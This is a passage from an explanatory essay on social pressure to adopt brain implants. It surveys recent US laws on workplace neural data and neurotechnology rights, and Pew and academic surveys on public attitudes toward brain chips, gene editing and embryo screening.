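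Two laws from 2026 come closer to the problem of pressure. California's workplace surveillance law, signed on 30 September, bars employers from using AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect neural data, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that such tools can predict when someone will be productive or need a break. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further in principle, recognising a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology and a right to protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". But the act sets no penalties and leaves its key terms undefined. An advisory council has until January 2027 to propose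 definitions and further protections.

In 2006 Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other states have passed similar rules. But an employer who hired whoever performed best would probably not break any of these laws, even if all the best performers had implants.

### What people say they want

Most Americans don't want a brain implant for enhancement. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 adults (Fortune, 2022) about chips that would help people think faster and more accurately. Gizmodo reports that 78% would not want one, and Pew found that 63% saw the chips as meddling with nature and crossing a line. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad, and 57% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

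McKnight's Senior Living reported that in an earlier Pew survey of more than 4,000 people, 66% did not want a chip and 32% did. Opposition may have grown since then, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed. Both surveys also predate Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, and people may feel differently now that they have seen patients use one.

Opinion on gene editing depends heavily on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew survey of 2,537 adults, 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19% approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. Willingness to use the technology may be higher than approval of it. In *Public Views on Polygenic Screening of Embryos* (2023), Meyer and colleagues asked more than 6,800 Americans to imagine a free and safe service that slightly raised their child's chance of attending a top college.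 About 28% said they would probably use gene editing for this, and 38% said the same of embryo screening. People were more willing when told that 90% of others in their position used the service than when told that 10% did.

That last result suggests how a society could end up with implants that most of its members had rejected in surveys. Someone who refuses a chip today is picturing a world in which hardly anyone has one. Pew also found that 59% would find the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. An off switch would make the effects easier to reverse, but Ben would fall behind if he used it during working hours while Ana left hers on.
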